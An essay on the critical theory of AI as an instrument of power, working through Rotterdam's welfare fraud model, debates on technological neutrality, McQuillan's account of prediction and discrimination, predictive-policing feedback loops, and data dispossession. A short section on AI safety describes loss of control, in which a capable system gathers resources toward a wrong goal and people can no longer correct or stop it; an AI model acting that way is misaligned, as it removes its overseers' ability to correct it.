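# The critical theory of AI as an instrument of power, and its dispute with AI safety

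## What it means to say that AI is not neutral

The critical theory of AI is a branch of social theory that treats artificial intelligence as an instrument of power. Its proponents argue that machine learning, software that derives its rules from recorded examples, extends the power of the states and companies that own it. AI safety is a field of research into preventing harm from AI, and many people in it think the gravest danger is an advanced system that its makers cannot control. The two groups disagree about which harms are real, which should come first and what governments should do. Much of this dispute goes back to an older argument about whether a tool can carry values or only the people who make and use it can.

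A fraud score that the city of Rotterdam gave to people on welfare is a good example to work through, because outsiders have seen almost all of its parts.

### From case files to a decision

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to pick some of the recipients it investigated for fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its source code. The newsroom then found the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the code behind a set of charts.

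The training data were records of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Investigators had found these people through random draws, anonymous tips, sweeps of a single group (such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) and the model's own earlier selections. Including the model's selections created a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it later trains on. The resulting data were unrepresentative. About half the records were labelled as fraud, although the city found some irregularity in only about 21 percent of a random sample. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a proportional sample would have included about 880, and age influenced the score more than any other variable.

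Someone also had to decide what the model should predict. The files record what investigators concluded, which is a proxy for fraud, meaning something measurable that a model predicts in place of what people care about. Rotterdam's proxy covered a wide range of infractions because the law requires claimants to report any change in their finances or living situation. Amsterdam later developed a similar system called Smart Check, chose the label "investigation worthy" for it, and admitted that staff could interpret that label subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

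France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, faced the same choice on a larger scale. In SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), claimants' groups that are suing over the agency's model say it produces more than 13 million scores a month. At a meeting of the agency's ethics committee, someone asked why the model looked only for overpayments and not for underpayments. The answer, according to the minutes in CNAF (2025), was that claimants or local offices correct 90 percent of underpayments over time, but only 40 percent of overpayments. That is a reasonable ground for the choice, but the agency could have chosen differently. A model aimed at the remaining underpayments would have sent staff to find people to whom the state owed money.

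Rotterdam's staff then selected 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about twenty measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The inputs did not explicitly include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to a WIRED investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, but language partly stood in for them. When Braun and colleagues ran copies of the data through the model, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to cross the high-risk threshold as people with strong Dutch.

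The model itself was a stack of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by up to nine questions ("Is your gender female?") and ends in a number, and each new tree corrects for the mistakes of the trees before it. The sum, rescaled, is a score between 0 and 1. "Mistake" has an exact meaning here. For yes-or-no labels the usual measure is log loss, which for one record is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

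where p is the score and y is 1 for "yes fraud" and 0 for "no fraud". A score of 0.9 for a person with the label "no fraud" costs 2.30, a score of 0.6 costs 0.92 and a score of 0.1 costs 0.11. But a score of 0.1 for a person with the label "yes fraud" also costs 2.30. Left alone, then, the formula counts strong suspicion of an honest claimant as exactly as bad as strong trust in a dishonest one. A city that disagrees has to change the weights by hand. Amsterdam did change them, for a related purpose: after its first model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others, its team made some records count for more and others for less, according to nationality.

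A risk score has no effect until someone chooses a cut-off. Rotterdam ranked its claimants and treated the top tenth as high risk, and it investigated an average of about a thousand people a year from the top of the list. The top tenth is the same size whether fraud is common or rare, so the cut-off reflected how many investigations the city wanted to run. Amsterdam instead used a fixed cut-off of 0.56. The city had built its system to reduce investigations, but they increased during the live pilot, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low.

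Rotterdam officials then investigated the people the model had flagged. They checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors. The model was a weak predictor, which the city rated in its own documents as 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, it means roughly 32 in a hundred instead of 21. The city's programmers had also written a test for whether particular groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they never received the fraud labels, so they could show whom the model flagged more often but not whether it was wrong about those people more often.

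A large language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, so nobody needs to label a record as fraud or not. Developers then tune it on sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The human choices are largely about which text to include and whose judgements to use.

### Whether a tool can carry values

The neutrality thesis is the claim that a technology carries no values of its own and that only its uses are good or bad. The philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt defended it in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He argues that values are things people hold and act on, and that we cannot find them by inspecting an object. The Rotterdam case fits his account fairly well, because each step above was somebody's decision, and anyone with a complaint can take it to the officials who made it.

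Similar techniques can also serve the opposite purpose. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people and send them money. Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) reports that the rural programme identified 47 percent of poor individuals, whereas selection by area would have identified 33 percent. The CNAF uses its data to target campaigns that help people claim benefits, according to a footnote in CNAF (2026).

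Welfare agencies rely on a version of the neutrality thesis when they call a model an aid and stress that people make the decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did so when it confirmed that it was testing a model to help choose claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). In October 2026 the department had told MPs that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, but a model that sends someone's claim to review has already affected that person, whoever makes the final decision.

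Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued that designs make some uses easier than others and can settle a political dispute without a vote. In his best-known example, which draws on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beach. Winner also made a stronger claim in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), that a few technologies, such as the atomic bomb, require a particular kind of authority.

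Bernward Joerges disputed this story in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999), arguing that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, that low bridges were common on such roads, and that other routes led to the beach. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later compared bridge heights and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were substantially lower than those on comparable roads of the period. This gives Caro's version some support but doesn't prove what Moses intended.

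Winner's argument can stand without the bridges, because his other examples don't depend on anyone intending harm. One is the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California. Only large farms could afford it, and within about a decade the number of tomato growers in the state fell from roughly 4,000 to 600. Nobody had to plan that outcome. Nor did anyone have to plan the risk created by a single requirement in Togo's programme. Recipients needed access to a phone and a valid SIM card, so the 15 percent of people in households without a phone risked exclusion however accurate the model was. The main difficulty for the neutrality thesis is that users' good intentions do not remove such effects. Pitt can correctly reply that the designers could have chosen otherwise, but Winner agrees with that.

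Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under Herbert Marcuse, goes further in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) and later books. He argues that technical systems embody a social order, and that this order could be different. He calls the mechanism the "technical code", a rule that translates a social interest into what looks like a plain engineering requirement. For example, boilers on American steamboats burst and killed passengers for decades until Congress imposed safety standards in 1852, despite the owners' resistance. Engineers then came to see those standards as part of what a proper boiler is, rather than as the result of a political dispute.

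On this view, the important fact about Rotterdam is that targeting fraud and ranking all claimants by suspicion made sense for an office whose task is to catch people out. Other specifications were available. Minutes from CNAF (2025) record that the Council of Europe has since 2017 invited governments to give up such targeting models in favour of random selection, or at least to justify the targeting very rigorously. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates got the city to drop age from Smart Check and use fewer variables, then asked it to stop the experiment altogether. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied.

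Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, also deny that AI is neutral or inevitable. The second denial matters as much as the first, because there would be little to argue about if a technology embodied values and nobody could change it. Pitt, Winner and Feenberg could agree on every fact about Rotterdam and still recommend different things: better officials, a better model, or a welfare office that does not begin from suspicion.

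### Critical theory

Feenberg's view comes out of critical theory, which is social theory that explains how a form of domination works in order to help end it. Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research (the home of the "Frankfurt School"), gave the term its meaning in "Traditional and Critical Theory" (1937). In his account, a traditional theorist stands outside the thing under study, gathers facts, brings them under general propositions and checks those propositions against more facts. Horkheimer objected that history has shaped both the facts and the observer. Scientists who forget this can become very good at keeping society running as it is. A critical theorist studies how the facts came about and whose interests the existing social arrangement serves, and wants to change that arrangement.

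Rotterdam's model is an almost pure example of traditional theory, in which the case files are the facts and the fitted rule is the proposition. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes take Horkheimer's critical approach to the model. They trace how norms about race and gender entered Dutch welfare practice and then the algorithm's categories, and they argue that such scrutiny could have exposed the biases before the city started using the model. The claim is plausible, but they make it when the biases are already public. A real test would be to make a prediction about a system that nobody has yet audited.

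Herbert Marcuse, Horkheimer's colleague, supplied the idea of technological rationality, a habit of mind that equates being reasonable with fitting efficiently into an apparatus that other people have set up. In 1941 he illustrated it with a driver who picks a route from a highway map and does best by obeying the signs. He still thought then that technology by itself could serve either liberty or authoritarian rule. By *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he had concluded that technology could no longer be considered neutral, because the domination of nature and the domination of people had developed together through the same methods.

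Several writers now apply this tradition to AI, but they disagree on how. Rosalie Waelen argues in "Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory" (2022) that AI ethics already belongs to it, because the principles in its guidelines, such as privacy and transparency, are about who gains and loses power. Simon Lindgren's *Critical Theory of AI* (2023) draws on later theories of ideology and discourse to ask how one picture of AI came to seem natural. Rainer Mühlhoff is much harsher on mainstream ethics than Waelen. In the *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the conclusion to his book *The Ethics of AI* (2025), he demands that thinkers work out which interests produced the current idea of AI before they judge any application of it. In his view, researchers who only measure a model's fairness are fixing the industry's bugs for free. Dan McQuillan, another of the harsher critics, argues that prediction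 from past records preserves the discrimination in them.

Mühlhoff recommends seeing AI as a network of people, firms and machines. He says outright that he does so for the critical viewpoint this opens up, not because it is truer than other views. That may be a good reason to adopt a perspective, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether an AI system could in fact act against its makers.

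### Safety, alignment and existential risk

Much of AI safety deals with that question of fact. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its developers or users intend. Mühlhoff says instead that the companies need aligning, through regulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. Some safety researchers expect this because gathering resources would help a capable system pursue a wrong goal. Their argument also conflicts with the neutrality thesis, since it describes a disaster in which no user intends harm.

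An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use. The second part of the definition would include a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether such risks should define their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a deliberately plain definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They say many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but talk and act as though the subject were catastrophes from future systems, or a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias, privacy or the private concentration of power then ends up at the margin of the field or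 outside it. Under the plain definition, testing Rotterdam's model for bias is as much AI safety research as studying deception in a future system.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about which concept of AI safety would be best to have, so a survey of current usage would not refute them. Where the boundary is drawn influences who reads whom, which projects get funded and which experts politicians consult. They want each effort judged by how well it reduces harm, and they want researchers on both social and catastrophic harms included in the political conversation. A safety researcher who believes that extinction is a real possibility can accept all of this and still put preventing it first, because the definition determines only what counts as safety work. Mühlhoff would object instead that the phrase "harms from AI systems" keeps attention on the system and away from its owner.

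Safety researchers are no more uniform than the critics. Some write theoretical arguments about machines that do not exist, while others test whether current models produce hate speech or help with dangerous chemistry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety.

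## How prediction is said to preserve discrimination

In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan, who teaches computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, gives one of the fullest accounts of how a score like Rotterdam's can become a means of domination. He argues that a model finds correlations in past records, and optimisation then ranks people by them. In his account, institutions short of money use the ranking to decide who gets what is left. People near the bottom lose money, medicine or the right to travel, and nobody gives them a reason they can contest.

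In *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he told Hendrix (2025) that by AI he means neural networks and the institutions and ideas around them. Rotterdam's decision trees fall outside that definition, but they fit his argument better than several of his own examples do.

### What a model takes from the records

McQuillan (2019), in *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, explains machine learning through the least squares fit. Someone has a scatter of points and wants the straight line that best describes them. For each possible line a + bx, they take the gap between the line and every point, square the gaps and add them up:

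Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

The best line is the one with the smallest total error. A neural network has many more inputs and can draw far more complicated boundaries, but it is also trained by reducing the total error over recorded examples. McQuillan stresses that the result is a set of correlations. Reducing the error does not distinguish a cause of fraud from something that happened to accompany fraud in the files.

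A made-up example shows how discrimination gets into the predictions. A hundred claimants live on each of two streets, and ten on each street have broken a rule. Inspectors visit 80 homes at random on the first street and 40 on the second. On average they find eight rule-breakers on the first and four on the second, and they record everyone else as honest. If the street is the model's only input, everyone on a street gets the same score p. The average log loss for a street, as defined in the Rotterdam example, is lowest when p equals the share of claimants there with a recorded offence, so the best scores are 0.08 and 0.04. The first street looks twice as risky because inspectors visited twice as many homes there, and more data of the same kind would not change the ratio.

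The usual test would not expose the mistake either. Developers normally hold back some of the records and check the model's predictions against them. Wendy Chun, a media theorist, objects in *Discriminating Data* (2021) that this counts a model as correct when it reproduces the past. On the two streets, the held-back records would have the same two-to-one ratio, so the model would pass.

So the first step follows from the mathematics, provided the records are skewed. If the inspectors had visited the same number of homes on each street, the same formula would have given equal scores. But accurate records would not satisfy McQuillan either. Suppose employers have long refused to hire people from one street, and the resulting poverty leads to more missed payments. Accurate payment records will show a real difference between the streets, and a lender who relies on them will charge the poorer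 street more, even though the data contain no errors to correct.

### When the model helps to write the records

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen. This adds a further problem, because the forecast influences where police look and therefore what they record.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day a single patrol goes to the district with more records and logs one incident there. After 100 days the records stand at 160 and 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 percent. After n days the share is (60 + n)/(100 + n), which approaches 100 percent as n grows. The second district's count would stay at 40 even if it had twice as much crime as the first, because the patrol never goes there.

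This result depends on strong assumptions. Residents never report anything, so only the patrol adds to the records. The patrol finds exactly one incident wherever it goes, so there is always enough crime to log and the sight of a patrol car deters nobody. Old records count as much as new ones. Deleting the old ones would make things worse, since the second district's 40 records would expire and nothing would replace them. The whole patrol also goes to the district with the most records, however small the difference.

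The outcome depends heavily on the rule for sending patrols and on whether residents report crime:

| Rule | Records after 100 days | First district's share | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol goes where there are more records | 160 and 40 | 80% | approaches 100% |
| Same rule, but residents of each district also report one incident a day | 260 and 140 | 65% | approaches 67% |
| Patrol divides its time in proportion to the records | 120 and 80 | 60% | stays at 60% |
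| Patrol divides its time equally | 110 and 90 | 55% | approaches 50% |

A proportional split stops the growth but leaves the original error uncorrected. An equal split corrects the error, though it takes 900 days to bring the share down to 51 percent.

Random sampling reveals the true crime rates much sooner. Suppose the patrol ignores the records on one day in ten and chooses a district by coin toss. Over 100 days it spends about five of those ten days in each district and finds one incident a day in both, which is direct evidence that crime is equal. The totals would still be misleading, at 155 and 45, so someone has to analyse the random days separately. Rotterdam had randomly selected cases but mixed them in its training data with cases it had found in other ways.

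Danielle Ensign and colleagues worked out the general theory in "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (2018). They modelled the crime records of two districts as balls in an urn, with a colour for each district. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn decides which district police patrol, and if they find an incident there, another ball of that colour is added. If the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with 60 balls for the first and 40 for the second, the first district's share drifts for a while and then settles. The final share depends partly on chance, but it averages 60 percent, and most runs end within about ten points of that. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share eventually approaches 100 percent, as if almost all the crime happened there.

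Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents the patrol finds, keeping each with a probability equal to the other district's share of the records. If the records are split 60 to 40, a hundred patrols visit the first district 60 times and keep 40 percent of what they find, which is 24 incidents. They visit the second 40 times and keep 60 percent, which is also 24. To do this, the police need to know how often they have looked in each place, but not the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also found that reports from residents weaken the loop without removing it, as the second row of the table shows.

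Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea in "To Predict and Serve?" (2016) by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The forecasts would have sent officers mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose. However, the extra policing was only simulated, and PredPol said that it did not forecast drug crime. Drug offences are also close to the worst case because, unlike most burglaries, they rarely have a victim who calls the police.

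McQuillan relies heavily on a different system, ShotSpotter, a network of microphones in parts of cities such as Chicago. He describes it in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an article adapted from the book. When software and a human analyst classify a bang as a gunshot, police arrive expecting to meet someone armed. The software does not make forecasts from crime records. It resembles the example of the two districts only in that the authorities detect more gunfire where they have put microphones, which McQuillan says are in communities of colour.

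Once the police adopt a rule like the one in the first row, the loop is mathematically certain, but the mathematics doesn't require them to adopt such a rule.

### Why the results look neutral

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues in *Race After Technology* (2019) that new technologies reproduce old inequalities, but people regard them as more objective than the openly racist systems that came before. She calls this pattern the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. On her account, a police chief could more easily defend sending every patrol to one district if software recommended it than if the chief had only a hunch. Many of her examples involve no hostility. In one, a navigation app reads out Malcolm X Boulevard as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", presumably because its developers had a rule for Roman numerals and had not thought about Black history.

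Part of Benjamin's argument is that people defer to a score because it looks objective, and the evidence for this is mixed. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of possible child neglect. She wrote in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the staff who were supposed to check the model seemed instead to be learning from it. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later examined a fault that caused staff in the same county to see some wrong scores, and found that they were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. So the staff used their own judgement at least some of the time, which is more than Benjamin's account suggests.

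Safiya Noble, who studies information and media, extended the argument to search engines in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). In 2011 she searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography at the top of the results. She stresses that such results come from a company that earns its money from advertising, though many people treat them as a picture of the world. Unlike the harm in Rotterdam, the harm here lies in what other people learn to associate with a group, and in what a girl finds when she searches for people like herself. Nobody lost a benefit or went to prison because of the search. Google had changed the results by the following year, though it still decided what everyone saw. The change suggests that the earlier ranking was a commercial choice rather than a technical necessity.

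Chun's main subject is the habit of grouping people by similarity. A simple version averages the outcomes of the ten people on file who are most similar to a given person. If six of the ten defaulted on a loan, the person's predicted risk is 0.6. Network scientists justify such methods by citing homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word in 1954 in a study of friendship in two American housing projects. Chun re-examined their material and argues that later researchers turned a limited finding into something like a law of nature. People who live among others of their own race may have chosen their neighbours, or landlords and mortgage lenders may have decided where they could live. A model that treats the resulting clusters as natural assigns each person the prospects of their current neighbours.

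Airbnb's "trait analyzer", as McQuillan describes it, shows the danger. According to the company's patent, the score draws on a database of a person's associations as well as on the person. Some users with excellent reviews have lost their accounts for "security reasons", apparently because of whom they knew, though Airbnb would not confirm this. Averaging over similar people can serve good or bad uses, but someone must first decide what counts as similar. A company that measured similarity by payment history alone would group people differently from one that measured it by friendships.

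### From a ranking to a ration

McQuillan objects to fraud models mainly because they rank people. He argues that the ranking imposes a single idea of what is best and sorts people into deserving and undeserving by that standard. On this view, even a perfectly accurate model in Rotterdam would have ranked poor people by suspicion. Critics of fraud models usually object to false positives, the innocent people a model flags, which McQuillan called the lesser problem in his 2019 talk.

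He also thinks that such a list hides what the people on it have in common. In *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan (2019) complains that analysts ignore shared conditions because these have no predictive value. He is right about least squares. Suppose x in the formula stands for a benefit cut that hit every claimant in the city. Since x is the same for everybody, the term bx adds the same amount to every prediction and moves nobody up or down the list. An official who reads the list sees how claimants differ but doesn't see the cut. If an analyst added claimants from a city that made no cut, x would vary, and it might matter more than any other variable. The cut goes unseen because the office chose to look for suspect claimants instead of policies that cause hardship.

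A benefits agency does not even have to rank people by their scores. It could use the same predictions to estimate how many staff it will need next month, without looking at any individual's score. McQuillan attributes the ranking to austerity. After the 2008 financial crash, governments cut public budgets while demand for services rose. In his account, officials hoped that algorithms would close the gap and that adopting them would distract people from the decision to cut. The result, which he calls rationing, made a decision about how much to spend on the poor look like a technical exercise in finding the right recipients.

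Eubanks gives better evidence for this than McQuillan does. In Los Angeles, homeless people answered a long survey about their health, habits and history, and received a vulnerability score from 1 to 17. Staff used the scores to match people with housing, but there was far too little housing, so many people disclosed intimate details and got nothing. In Indiana, the state moved welfare decisions from local caseworkers to call centres and an automated eligibility system. The state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. It often gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason, which could mean a single missing signature.

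These cases strongly support the claim about institutions, but neither system was trained on past records. The Los Angeles score added up points from a questionnaire, and Indiana's system applied rules, so a government can ration without machine learning. Togo's programme, by contrast, used machine learning to give money to poor people. McQuillan would still call that targeting, and he wants technology that raises up whole populations. He has a strong case if the budget can cover everyone, because then nobody needs a ranking. Otherwise, the shortage remains even if the model is rejected, and someone has to choose between a ranking, a queue and a lottery. Much of the disagreement between McQuillan and people who build such systems is about whether the budget is really fixed.

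McQuillan's most serious charge is that rationing by algorithm will kill people. He borrows the term "necropolitics" from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who uses it for a state's power to decide who may live and who must die. McQuillan cites an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of British austerity, and pandemic guidelines that classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail" and so gave them lower priority for ventilators. Budget cuts and human guidelines produced those harms. McQuillan himself says that the hundreds of AI tools developers built for Covid-19 made no real difference. His charge is so far a forecast, and he presents the pandemic as a preview of what AI will do.

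### Decisions without a reason

The last step of the argument concerns people on the wrong side of a cut-off. In law and philosophy, a "state of exception" is a government's suspension of the law in an emergency. McQuillan argues that algorithms create small, permanent states of exception, in which a person loses something as if by law but without any legal process. His model is the American no-fly list. According to a leaked guide, officials needed only well-developed suspicion, not concrete facts, to put someone on it. McQuillan expects statistical correlation to replace that suspicion.

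McQuillan also gives the medical example of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients on their risk of overdosing on opioids. Vets sometimes prescribe opioids and sedatives for sick dogs in the owner's name, so some owners have looked like addicts. He reports that people with painful conditions such as endometriosis have gone without medication as a result. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult a database of this kind or face professional sanctions, so even a doctor who doubts the score has a reason to follow it.

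In most of these examples, somebody could have given a reason and didn't. The American government kept its criteria secret, and Airbnb refused to comment. A pharmacist with access to the file could have noticed the dog. McQuillan's stronger point is about a mathematical obstacle in neural networks, which combine so many weights that no one can translate the calculation into terms a person could follow. With a simple linear score, an official can list how much each input added to the total. With a model made of 500 decision trees, outsiders can at least change one input at a time and watch the result, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. They could do the same with a large neural network, but the results would describe its behaviour around one case and wouldn't amount to a rule.

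Louise Amoore, a political geographer, doubts that opening the model to inspection would help much. In *Cloud Ethics* (2020) she argues that an algorithm's output condenses a vast number of weighted possibilities into one result, and that no single person or line of code is its author. So when a claimant asks who decided, and why, there is no answer in the form they expect. She adds that people cannot give a full account of themselves either, so she does not treat human decisions as a transparent standard that machines fail to meet.

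This last point creates a difficulty for McQuillan, who appeals to due process. Courts ask for a ground that the claimant can dispute, such as an undeclared bank account, and have never asked for a full explanation of a caseworker's thinking. Even a fully transparent score may not provide such a ground. "People with poor Dutch had more irregularities in our files" explains why a claimant's score was high, but it contains no accusation for the claimant to answer. The problem therefore applies to any decision about an individual that is based on how similar people behaved, whether or not it involves a neural network.

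The law determines whether claimants actually lose the right to a reason. A legislature can forbid an agency to stop a payment based on a score, or require the agency to prove its case with evidence about the person. McQuillan expects little from legal remedies. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), an otherwise admiring reviewer, thinks he dismisses Europe's data protection law too quickly, citing Meta's decision to hold back its social network Threads from the European Union, largely for fear of lawsuits by privacy campaigners. The delay lasted only about five months and had nothing to do with benefits, but a large company did change its plans because of a law that McQuillan considers weak.

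### From bureaucracy to fascism

According to Cabello Fernández-Delgado, McQuillan says that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'", and adopts the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism that promises the nation's rebirth. He does not say in the book that AI is fascist in itself. In his essays, he explains that far-right parties blame social problems on the innate characteristics of some group, and that a classifier sorts people by characteristics in their records. A government that wants to make life hard for immigrants would find such a classifier convenient. Officials who act on its results may also stop thinking about what they are doing, as Hannah Arendt said of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps. McQuillan recalls that IBM's German subsidiary sold punch-card machines to the Nazis, which at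 least shows that such a regime wanted to count and sort people and that a company was willing to help.

McQuillan calls such a fit a "resonance". Andrus and tang compare this idea with Langdon Winner's claim that some technologies require particular social arrangements (*Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*). They think McQuillan goes further, because he says AI also changes how its users see the world and makes divisions between "us" and "them" seem natural. If that is right, officials who work with risk scores should become more inclined to blame the poor for their poverty. Surveying officials before and after a system is introduced could test this, but neither McQuillan's essays nor the review cites such a study.

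McQuillan's language has become stronger. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), he wrote that AI systems are unproductive in practice but excel at "ranking, classification and exclusion". He also proposed another way AI could help the far right, in which a government promises that AI will repair public services, the services get worse, and angry voters turn to parties that offer them someone to blame. Two months later he told Hendrix that his view of AI and fascism was much the same. He admitted that he had not expected language models to become so good at imitation so quickly, though he still thought them worthless. His objection to ranking does not depend on whether they are worthless, since he had already said that a more accurate ranking would be no better.

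McQuillan's later essay *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* described the technologies of the far right as "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist", a much bolder claim than the book's. Its main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up to cut the American state. The department's staff had to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs in 30 days, and used an ordinary language model to do it. They instructed it in writing to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark diversity programmes for cancellation.

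The episode is alarming, but it is poor evidence for the word "innately". Someone typed in the hostility to diversity programmes; the model did not derive it from correlations in old records. Another administration could have typed in the opposite. The model's speed let a few people do in days what would otherwise have needed many civil servants, some of whom might have objected. McQuillan's *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), written as "emerging technofascism" became his theme, treats AI as diagnostic of deeper changes in the existing order. That reading suits the episode better because it does not require the software to be inherently political.

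McQuillan repeatedly makes the same move from what AI can do to what it must do. In *Non-Fascist AI* he says that prediction "leads inevitably to preemption", meaning action to change what would otherwise happen. But people forecast rain without trying to prevent it, and many interventions that do follow from predictions, such as moving people out of the path of a flood, are welcome. Elsewhere he warns that a sufficiently severe crisis will be enough to reunite racism and machine learning in a new eugenics. "Reunite" refers to the Victorian eugenicists who developed some of the statistics used in machine learning. A crisis might have that effect under a government that already wanted it. McQuillan could defend the weaker claim that institutions under financial pressure will usually use predictions punitively, and Rotterdam and Indiana are some evidence for it.

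Stürmer and Carrigan make a related complaint in their review. They praise McQuillan's explanations of machine learning but find them disconnected from the political argument, and they consider the link between AI and fascism tenuous. They also think much of what he says repeats an older criticism of bureaucracy. The examples of the two streets and the benefit cut supply some of the missing connection, since in both a specific property of the calculation produces the effect that McQuillan describes.

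The point about bureaucracy is harder to answer, because he calls AI an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order. Clerks with paper files also ranked the poor and refused them without explanation. The best reply on his behalf is that a model lowers the cost of judging each case. An office that pays clerks has to choose which families to examine, whereas France's benefits agency can run its model over its claimants every month.

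## How AI is said to dispossess people and deepen hierarchy

Rotterdam's fraud model ran on the city's own files and needed little computing power. A large language model needs millions of books and web pages, many people to write and judge sample answers, and data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Some critics therefore start by asking where these resources come from and who owns the result. They argue that AI depends on dispossession, the taking of data, work, land or control from people without their consent or a fair return. On this view, much of the harm happens before anyone scores a claimant, and it would remain even if every score were accurate.

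Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, gives the broadest version of the argument in *Atlas of AI* (2021). She traces AI's supply chain back through data centres, warehouses and mines, and describes AI as an extractive industry. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), quotes Crawford's figure that 99.8 percent of the earth removed in rare earth mining is waste, which mining companies dump in hills and streams. Crawford identifies harms that we would miss if we looked only at the software. It is harder to tell how much of the damage from mining AI causes, because phones, electric cars and wind turbines need the same metals.

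### Books and photographs

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, make a similar argument about data in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). Colonial powers declared land empty, or its owners unfit to manage it, and took it. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now treat daily life as a resource they can take in the same way. The companies get people to shop, talk and work on platforms that record what they do. They then claim the records through terms of service that hardly anyone reads, and profit from predictions based on them. Couldry and Mejias call this "data colonialism" and say it affects people in rich countries as well as poor ones. They expect it to prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as colonial plunder did for industrial capitalism.

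A lawsuit over books is a good test of the idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded millions of pirated books, and the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train models on books they have bought legally but may not use pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then settled for about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum of $750, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the list.

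Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensates writers for piracy. If Anthropic had bought a $20 paperback and scanned it for training, it would have owed nothing more under Judge Alsup's ruling, and the author would have earned an ordinary royalty of a dollar or two. Anthropic did buy and scan millions of printed books, and Alsup allowed it. Training without permission, the practice many writers object to most, can therefore cost a company no more than the price of a book. The settlement set no precedent for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes, and writers who accepted it can still sue over what Claude produces.

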